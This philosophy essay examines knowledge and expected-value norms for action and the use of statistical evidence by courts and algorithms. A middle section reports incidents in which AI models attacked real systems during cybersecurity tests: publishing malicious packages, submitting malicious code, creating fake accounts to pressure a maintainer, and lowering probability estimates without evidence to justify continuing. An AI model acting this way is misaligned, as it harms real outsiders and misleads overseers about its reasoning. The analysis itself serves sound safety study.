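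In 2002, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath proposed the converse principle, that if you know p, it shouldn't be a problem to act as if p is true. This makes knowledge sufficient for relying on a claim but leaves open whether one may rely on it without knowing it. The principle therefore gives no reason to criticize the person who sells a ticket for $5 because "it will lose", which is one of Hawthorne and Stanley's complaints about it.

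The principle has the surprising consequence that whether you know something can depend on what is at stake. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a bank. On Friday afternoon you want to deposit a check, but the line is long. You are 97 percent sure that the bank will be open on Saturday. Suppose avoiding the line is a gain of 1 and finding the bank closed on Saturday would be a loss of 5. The threshold for leaving it until Saturday is then 5/6, or 83 percent, so you can rely on the bank being open. If you would lose your house unless the money arrived by Monday, the loss might be 1,000 and the threshold 99.9 percent. Now you can't rely on the bank being open, though your evidence is the same. If knowing something always entitles you to rely on it, you don't know in the second case that the bank will be open, even if you did in the first.

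Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, defend only the modest claim that in some pairs of cases, a person has equally good evidence in both but knows in just one because the stakes differ. They deny that higher stakes always make knowledge harder to get. Their argument assumes that one can know something without being certain of it. Anyone who reserves "knowledge" for certainty can avoid the conclusion, but Fantl and McGrath know of no adequate defense of that position, so they accept pragmatic encroachment reluctantly.

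Their reluctance is understandable. On Fantl and McGrath's view, a passenger with an important interview in Foxboro may not know that her train stops there, but may come to know it when the interview is canceled, without learning anything about trains. Fantl and McGrath agree that this sounds wrong, but they think other theories have similarly odd results. Suppose leaked emails make you doubt that a politician is honest, and then the emails turn out to be forgeries. On most theories, you immediately know again that she is honest, which also feels too quick.

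Hawthorne and Stanley think that Fantl and McGrath get the explanation backward. They think that your not knowing whether the bank will be open explains why you shouldn't put off going, not the other way around. They also point out a problem with combining claims. Suppose an action earns you £19 but incurs a £10 fine under each of two laws that may be in force. You are 90 percent sure that each law is in force and 80 percent sure that both are. The expected fines are £18, so you should act. If you assume that the first law is in force, the expected fines rise only to £18.89, so you should still act, and the same is true of the second. If both are in force, the fines are £20 and you should not. So on Fantl and McGrath's account, you could count as knowing that each law is in force but not that both are, even after putting the two together.

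To avoid this, Hawthorne and Stanley give everything a person knows a probability of 1. People can then combine known premises without losing knowledge, which matters for any agent that reasons in many steps. The drawback is that someone who knows p ought to bet on p at any odds.

### Is knowledge necessary, or enough?

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues against both halves of Hawthorne and Stanley's principle. She challenges the claim that knowledge is necessary with the case of a woman who checks a train timetable online and sees an express at 12:20. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but an express happens to run at 12:20 this season too. The woman's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so she doesn't know there is a train. It still seems appropriate for her to plan around the 12:20.

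Hawthorne and Stanley say that in cases like this the woman breaks the norm but has an excellent excuse. Brown finds this unconvincing because, besides being blameless, the woman seems to have made no mistake in her reasoning, and her partner would have no complaint about it after learning of the hack. Brown's judgment seems right for someone who has to plan before she can discover the problem. But Hawthorne and Stanley can still say something useful about the website, since anyone who knew of the hack would want it fixed before the next timetable change.

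Brown disputes the claim that knowing a premise is enough to justify acting on it. She gives the example of a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and decided to remove his left kidney. In the operating room, the surgeon stops to read his notes. A puzzled student asks whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking. Similarly, Liz knows that she was born in England, but it would be foolish of her to bet her home on it to win £1.

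A supporter of pragmatic encroachment can say that the high stakes keep the surgeon and Liz from knowing. That doesn't explain what is wrong with risking £3 to win a millionth of a millionth of a penny, because the stakes are low and only the odds are terrible. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that such a bet may be right in this instance but reveals a bad habit, because the same person would also bet when she only thought she knew. Brown answers that the habit is dangerous only if she could easily make that mistake, in which case she probably didn't know in the first place.

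Brown concludes that the standard for relying on a claim varies with the situation, and may be knowledge, something less, or something more. This fits the way people talk, since they defend what they did with "the timetable said so" as well as "I knew", and criticize others with "you weren't certain". It also fits the rule that surgeons check the notes even when they know the answer. But her view gives no way to work out how high the standard should be in a new case, and the expected-value formula is at least an attempt to do that.

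Clayton Littlejohn defends a close link between knowledge and reasons, though he is sometimes taken for another critic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the same standard must govern premises for belief and premises for action. A host might have good reason to think that a bottle contains gin when it actually contains petrol. If the standard for belief were lower than the standard for action, she could properly conclude that she can make her guests another round of drinks, yet not be allowed to act on that conclusion. Littlejohn finds this absurd. His argument doesn't show that the shared standard is knowledge, because justification would fit the argument equally well.

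### Acting on known probabilities

The most obvious objection to the knowledge norm is that people often have to act without knowing. Suppose a driver reaches a fork in the road without a map or phone. She thinks the restaurant is probably on the left, so she goes left, which seems rational. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that it is. On their view, she may not use "the restaurant is on the left" as her reason, but she may use "it is more likely to be on the left", provided she knows that. They mean how likely it is given everything she knows, not how confident she feels. If three of the five people she asked pointed left, she can use that fact as her reason, even if she has no concept of probability.

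The two reasons lead people to act differently. Someone who thinks it will probably rain takes an umbrella on her walk, while someone who thinks it will rain stays at home. Similarly, the doctor who gets a "refer" result can act on her knowledge that about a third of such patients are ill, which justifies a referral but not starting treatment.

This reply removes most of the practical disagreement. Hawthorne and Stanley accept that expected value can determine what a person ought to do, and both sides would keep the lottery ticket at one cent, sell it at $5 and refer the patient. They still disagree about whether the agent must know the probabilities. On a purely subjective version of the expected-value view, an agent who is 99 percent confident for no good reason should act on that confidence. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she has no proper reason to act. Critics such as Eleonora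 Cresto object that people often act sensibly on probabilities they have never formed a clear belief about. But one can require that evidence support a probability without requiring the agent to know its exact value. With that amendment, the two sides disagree mainly about extreme bets and about whether the woman with the hacked timetable needs an excuse.

### When AI systems acted on a false premise

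In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In the tests, a model had to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In July Anthropic explained that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

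Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can know or believe anything, but we can still examine which premises its written reasoning used and how well the evidence supported them. The model Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company. Its false premise was that it was allowed to attack the company, which it based on little more than a shared name and its ability to reach the company's systems. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often.

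The most serious of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. It acted on the premise that everything it could reach was simulated. The premise was false, so it could not be known, and the knowledge norm rules it out as a reason. At the start the model was in a similar position to the woman with the hacked timetable, because its instructions gave it grounds for the premise, but that excuse weakened as the evidence came in. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the test, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. During the test, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion only three times.

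On the expected-value view, the model was also wrong to act. In a replay, Anthropic stopped it as it was about to register an account it needed for the upload, and asked how likely the target was to be real. The model answered 5 percent. A 95 percent chance of being in a simulation justifies acting only if harming real outsiders would be less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise would be good. Finishing a test seems unlikely to be worth that much, especially when little would have been lost by stopping. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite the risk, the model replied that registering an account was not itself harmful, but it also lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 percent or less, without any new evidence.

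In similar exchanges where the model had admitted that it might be doing real harm, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time. The source of a probability matters because an agent that can adjust its probabilities to suit its plans will pass any expected-value test it applies to itself. Hawthorne and Stanley's requirement that the probability be known would rule out such adjustments, and so would a requirement that it rest on evidence.

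### When better information changes little

If a false premise were the only cause of the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated this after an incident of its own in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

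*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. Just before the attack, the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue its task, and separately asked it about the situation.

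With about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would hurt a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

Anthropic's replays were somewhat more encouraging. Hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say so, but no less likely to act. But a plain statement in the latest output that the system was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. In 22 percent of these runs, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Where the information appears may explain part of the difference from AISI's results. A reminder of which systems were in scope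 stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier.

Both sets of replays were simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was right, and it might behave differently when the target is real. The models' answers may also be a poor guide to the information that drives their actions. Still, it is hard to blame the attacks in AISI's replay on missing information when the same model could use that information to answer a question correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored completing the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found in the model's answers supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, namely that the maintainer was simulated.

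The knowledge norm doesn't fully capture this fault. It restricts which claims an agent may use as reasons, but Hawthorne and Stanley say explicitly that it doesn't require anyone to use everything she knows. An agent could know that its target was a real person, leave that fact out of its reasoning, and still comply with the norm. The expected-value view does better, because the attack becomes less worthwhile as the probability of hurting someone rises, but only if the agent counts the harm as a loss. If L is close to zero, so is the threshold L/(L + B), and the agent will attack however likely it is that the victim is real. Better information made a large difference to Opus 4.7, but it can't restrain a system that gives no weight to the people it might harm.

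## Why might a 99 percent probability not justify acting against a person?

A lottery ticket can have a 99.99 percent chance of losing without its owner knowing that it will lose. Similarly, courts are often unwilling to hold someone responsible based on a statistic, even when it makes their responsibility very probable. Many AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, so the same objection may apply to those systems.

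### The prison yard and the Blue Bus

Suppose 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Hank was one of the 100, so the probability that he is guilty is 99 percent. Most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence. Now suppose the only evidence is instead a witness who says she saw Hank join the attack, and who is right in 95 percent of cases. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that people generally accept this as enough for a guilty verdict. Yet convicting on the word of such witnesses would punish about five innocent people in every 100 convicted, compared with one if everyone in the yard were convicted.

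The best-known civil example is the Blue Bus. A bus injures someone, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company runs most of the buses in the area. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, set the company's share at 70 percent and compare it with a witness who is 70 percent reliable. Courts would normally accept the witness but not the market share. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, raises the share to 90 percent. Courts would still be reluctant to rely on it, though few people, if any, would probably consider a single witness that reliable.

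The example comes from a real lawsuit. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to drive into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The courts ruled against her because "mathematical chances" in her favor were not enough.

Measured as a probability, the evidence in these cases meets the standard of proof. A civil claim has to be more likely true than false. The criminal standard has no official number, but *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges put it at 95 percent or less. The reluctance to act on such evidence is not limited to philosophers. According to Ross, psychologists have confirmed it in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

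The evidence against Hank is purely statistical, because it consists only of how common guilt is in a group he belongs to. Writers on the subject call the witness's evidence "individualized", but that label doesn't explain the difference, since the witness's 95 percent is a frequency too. Both figures also depend on which cases one counts, so the reference class problem can't explain the difference either.

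### A causal link

Thomson argues that individualized evidence has a suitable causal connection with the alleged fact. In her example, a taxi runs a woman off the road at night, and six out of ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection with the accident.

The evidence can also concern a cause of the accident, such as a party Red Cab might have given its drivers that evening that turned into a drunken brawl. Or the evidence and the accident may have a common cause. For example, a driver's drunkenness might have caused both the accident and the crash of a red taxi four blocks further on. Even a statistic can pass the test. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain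 both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

Blome-Tillmann gives a counterexample to Thomson's causal theory in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. A woman climbs the fence at a rodeo without paying, and hundreds of people follow her example. The organizers count 1,000 people in the seats but only 300 paid admissions, so 70 percent of the crowd didn't pay. They pick her at random and sue her. She helped cause the 70 percent figure by climbing the fence, but the figure seems no better as evidence against her than against anyone else in the seats. Thomson could say that this isn't a suitable kind of causal connection, but then her theory needs an account of which kinds are.

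Blome-Tillmann also objects that when a witness is mistaken, the alleged fact never happened and so can't have caused the testimony. A court misled by a good witness would then have had no individualized evidence. This objection seems less damaging, because Thomson allows that individualized evidence can point to something false.

### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues start with two people who each own a lottery ticket. The first hasn't seen the result, and the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of having won. The second had a ticket with better odds, but she has looked up the winning numbers in a newspaper and hers weren't there. Newspapers occasionally make mistakes, so there is still a one-in-a-million chance that she won. Most people would say that only the second owner knows she lost.

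The two owners differ in what they would have believed if their tickets had won. The first would still have thought her ticket had lost, while the second would have read that hers had won. A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. A finding based on a good witness is sensitive, because if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so. A finding based on market share is not sensitive, because the Blue Bus Company would still own 70 percent of the buses and the court would still blame it.

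Blome-Tillmann has a counterexample to this too. Sarah can't afford football tickets and watches every match in a pub. One Saturday she passes the stadium, sees people climbing in, and joins them. The evidence against her is a photograph of her in the stadium and the fact that 70 percent of the crowd hadn't paid. If she hadn't climbed in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The court's belief is therefore sensitive, but the evidence is no stronger than it would be against any other spectator.

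A false belief also can't be sensitive, since the person holds it even though it is false. If proof required sensitivity, a court that convicted an innocent man on excellent evidence would have failed to meet the standard of proof, when it may only have been unlucky. Enoch and colleagues reply that individual evidence fails the test when it is misleading, whereas even good statistical evidence fails it. They claim only that sensitivity matters in enough of the central cases. That claim is compatible with Sarah's case, but it doesn't give a court a rule for telling good evidence from bad.

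### Normic support

Smith's explanation uses a different example, in which 100 people carry televisions out of a store during a riot and the cash register shows that one of them paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of the televisions. If he turns out to be the customer who paid, nothing about the evidence needs explaining, because one of the 100 had to be. But if a witness swore she saw Joe steal the television and he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or mistook him for someone else.

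Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, we would need an explanation if the claim turned out to be false. Smith thinks a verdict requires this kind of support, which can't be reduced to a high probability. By his test, the evidence doesn't justify a verdict against either of Blome-Tillmann's gatecrashers, since nobody would have to explain why a particular spectator was one of the 300 who paid. The test also gives the same answer whether or not a witness is mistaken. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, consider this a major advantage, because a court has to judge the evidence before it knows who is guilty.

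The hardest case for Smith is a cold hit, in which police identify a suspect only by matching DNA from the crime scene to a database. A match with an innocent person would be an extraordinary coincidence, but coincidences sometimes happen without any special explanation. Smith therefore holds that a cold hit lacks normic support, though courts have convicted people on little else. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if DNA fails the test, virtually no other evidence used at trial can pass it. Enoch and colleagues add that nobody has a good account of what calls for an explanation, so Smith's test may be as hard to understand as the puzzle it is meant to solve.

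### Incentives instead of knowledge

Even if one of these tests distinguishes knowledge from a good bet, it doesn't follow that courts should care about the difference. Enoch and colleagues ask parents to choose the legal system their children will live under. One system convicts only when the court knows that the accused is guilty. The other relies on less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Refusing to use good statistics means accepting more mistakes, and in their view the law should never do that for the sake of knowledge.

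They still think courts have a practical reason to distrust statistics. They adapt this reason from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98 percent of the crowd are climbing it and courts convict on that figure alone, they will convict John whatever he does, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

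A little algebra shows the effect. Let a be the chance that a court fines John if he climbs the fence, b the chance that it fines him if he pays, and F the size of the fine. Climbing the fence raises his expected fine by

(a − b) × F.

Suppose a guard would accuse 70 percent of the people who climb in and 30 percent of those who pay. With a $100 fine, John's expected fine is $40 higher if he climbs in, which gives him a reason to buy a ticket. If the court instead relies on the share of the crowd that climbed in, he is equally likely to be fined either way, and the fine gives him no reason to pay. Under the same rule, a prisoner who sees 98 others attacking a guard would face no greater risk of punishment by joining in.

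Like sensitivity, this argument depends on what would happen if John paid, because the law deters him only if he would then avoid punishment. But the argument is about behavior, so it applies only where people can anticipate the evidence and adjust to it. Enoch and colleagues have no practical objection to statistics elsewhere. They expect the argument to permit DNA evidence, because offenders can rarely predict whether a sample from the scene will match their DNA.

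Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that how much the deterrence argument matters is an empirical question, which depends on how far statistics would weaken deterrence and how much deterrence contributes to obedience. Companies with lawyers may study how courts use evidence, but most people don't, and most have moral reasons not to assault anyone.

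### The Merit Argument

Holm extends the puzzle from courts to algorithms that decide who gets a benefit or a burden. He gives three examples:

- A bank uses software to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, based on such things as credit history, employment and demographic details.
- A county receives more reports of child mistreatment than its staff can investigate. Software gives one girl's case a risk score of 3 out of 10, so nobody visits her.
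- A clinic uses a program modeled on IDx-DR. A diabetic man scores 2 out of 10 for retinopathy, and the clinic tells him to come back in 12 months.

A score of 3 out of 10 means that three in ten children with the same recorded features suffer mistreatment. Holm thinks this is the same kind of evidence as the 99 guilty prisoners, and he argues against relying on it alone in what he calls the Merit Argument:

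1. If someone should get a benefit provided that she has a certain feature, then having that feature is what makes her merit it.
2. If a feature is what makes people merit a benefit, the decision-maker must be justified in believing that a person has it when allocating the benefit.
3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify that belief.
4. An algorithmic decision-maker with only purely statistical evidence therefore can't meet the requirement.
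5. So it should not allocate benefits on that evidence alone.

Holm defends the first premise with the example of a bank that lends to people with full-time jobs. The bank loses its employment records and has to use other data to predict who has a job. An applicant still merits the loan because she has a job, not because the software predicts that she has one. This seems right, but it leaves open how sure the bank must be.

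For the second premise, Holm draws on Lara Buchak's account of blame. Suppose someone stole your phone, and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. Even if men are ten times more likely to steal phones, you shouldn't blame Jake on that basis, either fully or in proportion to the probability. How much blame he deserves depends on what he did, so you first have to settle whether he did it. Holm thinks allocating a benefit also involves settling what a person is like and then judging what she merits.

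The comparison works much better for blame than for medical care. Where retinopathy is rare, a doctor should refer a patient whom IDx-DR flags, even though nobody would be justified in believing that the patient is ill. Holm's requirement would allow the clinic to offer a specialist examination only to patients it justifiably believes to be ill, so if the clinic had no other evidence, nobody would get one.

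The third premise rests on accounts such as sensitivity and normic support. Holm doesn't choose among them, because he thinks that together they make a strong case that something is missing. But the accounts in this debate, including Thomson's, disagree about which evidence counts as purely statistical, and this affects the fourth premise. A photograph of a man's own retina shows something his disease would have caused. On Thomson's test, that makes it individualized evidence, even if the program examining it learned from other people's eyes. A score based on his age and neighborhood would be much more like the evidence in the prison yard case.

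Enoch and colleagues say courts should use whichever procedure makes the fewest mistakes, and the most obvious objection is that a bank or clinic should do the same. Holm answers that a procedure's legitimacy depends on more than its accuracy. A decision about what someone merits expresses a judgment about that person, so it must rest on evidence that could justify the judgment, not just on a bet about what the person is like.

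But Holm finds it hard to accept that clinics must give up programs like IDx-DR. He concludes that the lack of individualized evidence is a reason against using an algorithm, but that greater accuracy, fairness or efficiency can outweigh it. He thinks institutions should say openly why they believe the gain is worth it. Allowing this trade-off makes his position more plausible but much weaker, since he doesn't say how large the gain must be.

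### A risk score and a DNA match

Schmidt and colleagues apply Smith's test to two programs that American courts have used and reach opposite conclusions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. COMPAS takes up to 137 pieces of information from a person's criminal record and an interview. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence. Justice Bradley accepted that the program compares an offender with a similar group and doesn't predict the "specific likelihood" that he will reoffend. But she found the sentence legitimate because the judge had also considered information about Loomis himself.

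Schmidt and colleagues think a score of this kind can't justify a harsher sentence by itself. If a man with a high score never commits another crime, that needs no explanation, because many people with high scores don't. They contrast this with a mother's report that her son has been taking harder drugs for years and getting into more trouble with the police. If he suddenly stopped, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion. They also think it unfair to lengthen a sentence because of features like poverty that a person can't change. Someone who will count as high-risk whatever he does has less reason to reform.

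These are good reasons to limit the use of COMPAS, but the case is a poor test of whether strong statistics are enough. The program is only about 65 percent accurate at predicting reoffending, so a judge could reject it for that reason alone. Schmidt and colleagues also acknowledge that individualized evidence can be unreliable, and the mother's prediction might be no better than the program's.

Their other case is Martell Chubbs, whom a court convicted of a 1977 murder. Only DNA connected him to the crime. One laboratory found that 1 in 10,000 unrelated Black people would match the sample. TrueAllele, a program that compares DNA, later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the sample was Chubbs's than if it came from an unrelated Black person.

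To turn this into a probability of guilt, Schmidt and colleagues assume that the killer could have been any of about 800,000 Black men in California, and that he left the DNA. Before the match, the odds that it was Chubbs were 1 to 800,000. After it, they are

1.62 × 10¹⁸ / 800,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹² to 1.

If TrueAllele is right, the chance of a mistake is about one in two trillion. But the same calculation using the laboratory's figure gives odds of 1 to 80, or a probability of about 1.2 percent. Schmidt and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele's figure is correct. Courts have generally let companies keep the methods and code of such programs secret, which makes it hard for a defendant to test the figure.

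Smith would say that even odds of two trillion to one are only a statistic. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the DNA match supports guilt because guilt is the best explanation of it. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single chain of events accounts for everything, but if someone else did, the match is a huge coincidence involving two unconnected people. They argue that when a claim is the best explanation of the evidence, it would be less normal for the claim to be false than true, so the evidence gives it normic support.

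One might object that this still relies on probability, since the coincidence is a bad explanation only because it is so unlikely. But Chubbs's guilt would explain why his DNA matches, whereas Hank's guilt wouldn't explain why he was in the yard. This difference is very close to Thomson's causal test, and it may be most of the reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Judges generalize too

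Chiao thinks the unease about algorithms in court comes from a powerful intuition that showing something is true of many people just like you is different from showing that it is true of you. He counters with a principle he considers hard to deny, that courts always have some reason to prefer accurate verdicts, even when other values outweigh that reason.

He first argues that judges generalize too. Suppose one judge follows a program that uses age, sex and the alleged crime to predict whether an arrested person will flee or offend before trial. Another judge considers the person's age, sex and manner in court, along with his criminal record, drug problem and lack of a steady job. The second judge also relies on beliefs about what such people tend to do. The main difference is that researchers have tested the program's generalizations against data, while the second judge's rest on personal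 experience.

Courts already accept some statistics, for instance to show that a trademark confuses consumers or to compensate large numbers of people injured by a product. Refusing statistics can also be unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented evidence that people who killed white victims were far more likely to get the death penalty than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, because he couldn't show that anyone had discriminated against him in particular.

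Chiao's second argument is about what it means for evidence to track the truth. Enoch and colleagues ask what a court would have believed if this defendant had been innocent. Chiao thinks it is at least as reasonable to ask how well a method separates guilty from innocent people over many cases. He asks this of the rule "believe that anyone in the yard was guilty", first counting only the prisoners in the yard and then adding 9,900 innocent people in the surrounding town.

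| Result of the rule | Yard only | Yard and town |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people it identifies | 99 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| Innocent people it clears | 0 of 1 | 9,900 of 9,901 |

The rule looks useless in the first column and excellent in the second. (Chiao says it clears 99 percent of innocent people in the second case, but his numbers give 99.99 percent.) Which column is right depends on what the investigators knew beforehand. If they had reason to suspect the whole town, learning that the attackers were all in the yard was very informative. But Chiao agrees that clearing people whom nobody suspected doesn't count in a method's favor. In the usual version of the story only the prisoners are suspects, so his recount doesn't show that the rule can pick out the innocent one.

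Chiao's argument about errors is stronger. Convicting everyone in the yard would produce 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, and acquitting everyone would do the reverse. Some critics say that a court wrongs an innocent man if all it can tell him is "you win some, you lose some". Chiao replies that an innocent man who spends years in prison is no less wronged if he was convicted on a witness's testimony. Chiao suspects that a court that trusts witnesses, knowing how often they are wrong, shows less regard for defendants than one that follows a more accurate statistic.

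Another objection is based on the rule of law. Courts are supposed to prevent arbitrary power by checking that the government is entitled to act in each case, not just in most cases like it. Chiao answers that the rule of law also requires judges to treat like cases alike, which they can do only by comparing people on a few features and ignoring the rest. He adds that a sufficiently reliable speed camera might protect drivers from arbitrary fines as well as a judge could. Whether a driver must be able to contest the fine is a separate question.

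Chiao claims that accuracy always counts in favor of an algorithm, and Holm claims that purely statistical evidence counts against one. Neither claims that these considerations are always decisive. Both can therefore be right, in which case the dispute is about how much weight each consideration should get.

### Profiles and particular crimes

Chiao and many of his opponents assume that group statistics can at least make a person's guilt more probable. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) deny this for criminal profiles, an important type of evidence. In *United States v. Vue* (1994), two brothers of Hmong ancestry faced drug charges in Minneapolis after someone sent a package of drugs to their address. Police data showed that 95 percent of the city's smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who made up 6 percent of the population.

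A simple calculation makes this look like powerful evidence. Bayes' theorem says that evidence E multiplies the odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio,

P(E | guilty) / P(E | innocent).

Here the ratio would be about 95 / 6, or 16. If the package alone made guilt 50 percent likely, the brothers' ancestry would raise it to about 94 percent.

Di Bello and colleagues say this calculation confuses two claims. The profile may make it more likely that someone commits a crime of this type at some point, but a trial is about whether he committed a particular crime at a particular time and place. Case-specific evidence bears on that crime because it is presumed to be causally connected to it. If a witness saw a young man running from a burglary, the suspect's being a young man counts against him in a way it wouldn't if we knew only that young men commit more burglaries.

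Di Bello and colleagues illustrate the problem with four equally common kinds of burglary. In wealthy areas, prior offenders commit 40 percent of daytime burglaries and 70 percent of nighttime ones. In poor areas, they commit 90 percent by day and 95 percent at night. The average is about 74 percent, so if 1 percent of the population are prior offenders, the average likelihood ratio is 74. But that average hides differences such as the 40 percent share for daytime burglaries in wealthy areas, and usually nobody has such a detailed breakdown. The researchers conclude that the prior-offender profile's value for a specific crime is unknown, so it shouldn't count as evidence of guilt.

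The example seems to support a weaker conclusion. Even for the daytime burglary, the likelihood ratio is 40 / 1, so a prior conviction would still multiply the odds of guilt by 40. A profile would be worthless only if it fit people who commit that kind of crime no more often than it fit everyone else. The analysis does show that a ratio taken from citywide data can be badly wrong for the crime on trial, and software that learns from such data has the same weakness.

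It also helps explain why people object less to risk scores before a trial. A judge deciding on bail has to estimate whether someone will commit any offense, and a profile may be good evidence of that. Chiao similarly argues that what the judge has to establish is itself a probability. This challenges the view of Schmidt and colleagues that a prediction used in sentencing needs individualized evidence. Their best reply is that a longer sentence is a punishment, so it should depend on more than risk.

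Di Bello and colleagues distinguish the prison yard case from profiling because being in the yard is only incidentally connected with violence, whereas a real profile uses traits that people think are linked to the crime. They don't claim to solve the prison yard problem.

### What each side must give up

The prison yard is puzzling because three plausible claims can't all be true:

- A court may convict Hank on the word of a witness who is right 95 percent of the time.
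- A court may not convict him because 99 of the 100 prisoners were guilty.
- If some evidence is strong enough for a conviction, so is any other evidence that makes guilt at least as probable.

One could reject the first claim and demand more than a single witness, as Scots law traditionally has by requiring corroboration. But Smith points out that a witness and a stolen television found in Joe's home might together still leave more doubt than the 99 percent statistic, so requiring corroboration does not solve the puzzle.

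Thomson, Smith and Holm must reject the claim that evidence making guilt equally probable is equally good grounds for conviction. They then have to explain why a defendant should accept a higher risk of wrongful conviction for the sake of a better kind of evidence. Enoch and colleagues reject the same claim, but only where convicting on statistics would weaken the incentive to obey the law. If convicting Hank on the 99 percent figure had no such effect, they would have no practical reason to treat that figure as worse evidence than a witness's testimony.

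Chiao must give up the blanket ban on convicting Hank. For him, whether to convict depends on how bad each mistake would be. By the expected-value formula, a 99 percent probability is enough if convicting an innocent prisoner is less than 99 times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is worse than that can acquit Hank without a special theory of statistical evidence, but would have to reject the 95 percent witness too.

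## What justification is owed to the person affected?

The dispute over Hank was about whether the evidence against him is good enough. Even when it is, the person affected may have another complaint. Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank patients who need a kidney, and the program puts a man named Tom fairly low. The ranking may be right, and the hospital may have excellent evidence that the program is reliable. But if the staff can tell Tom only that the computer put him there, he can't know whether anyone had a good reason to put other people ahead of him.

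Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example and suggest why the hospital might owe Tom a justification. People who must state their reasons open those reasons to criticism, which is a check on their power. They may also notice a mistake in the process. Finally, giving Tom reasons shows respect for him, even if his place in the queue stays the same. If the ranking never went wrong, there would be no mistakes to notice or abuses of power to check, but the hospital could still wrong Tom by failing to show him respect, even though its decision was correct.

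Babic and colleagues think the case for justifying an automated decision is strongest when the decision is about scarce resources or has severe consequences. They think some decisions need no justification, such as the individual trades a financial program makes. For decisions between these extremes, they think people might have to apply for a justification.

Tom could ask the hospital for three different things:

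- Transparency is information about how the system reached its output, such as which entries in Tom's record lowered his rank.
- Justifiability means that there are good reasons for the decision which someone can give him, for instance that the patients above him are sicker and more likely to survive the operation.
- Contestability is a way to challenge the decision and overturn it if it is wrong, perhaps by showing that the hospital used an old blood test.

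### Causes and good reasons

Babic and colleagues argue that justifiability matters more than transparency. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. For example, John gives blood because he fears he has a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

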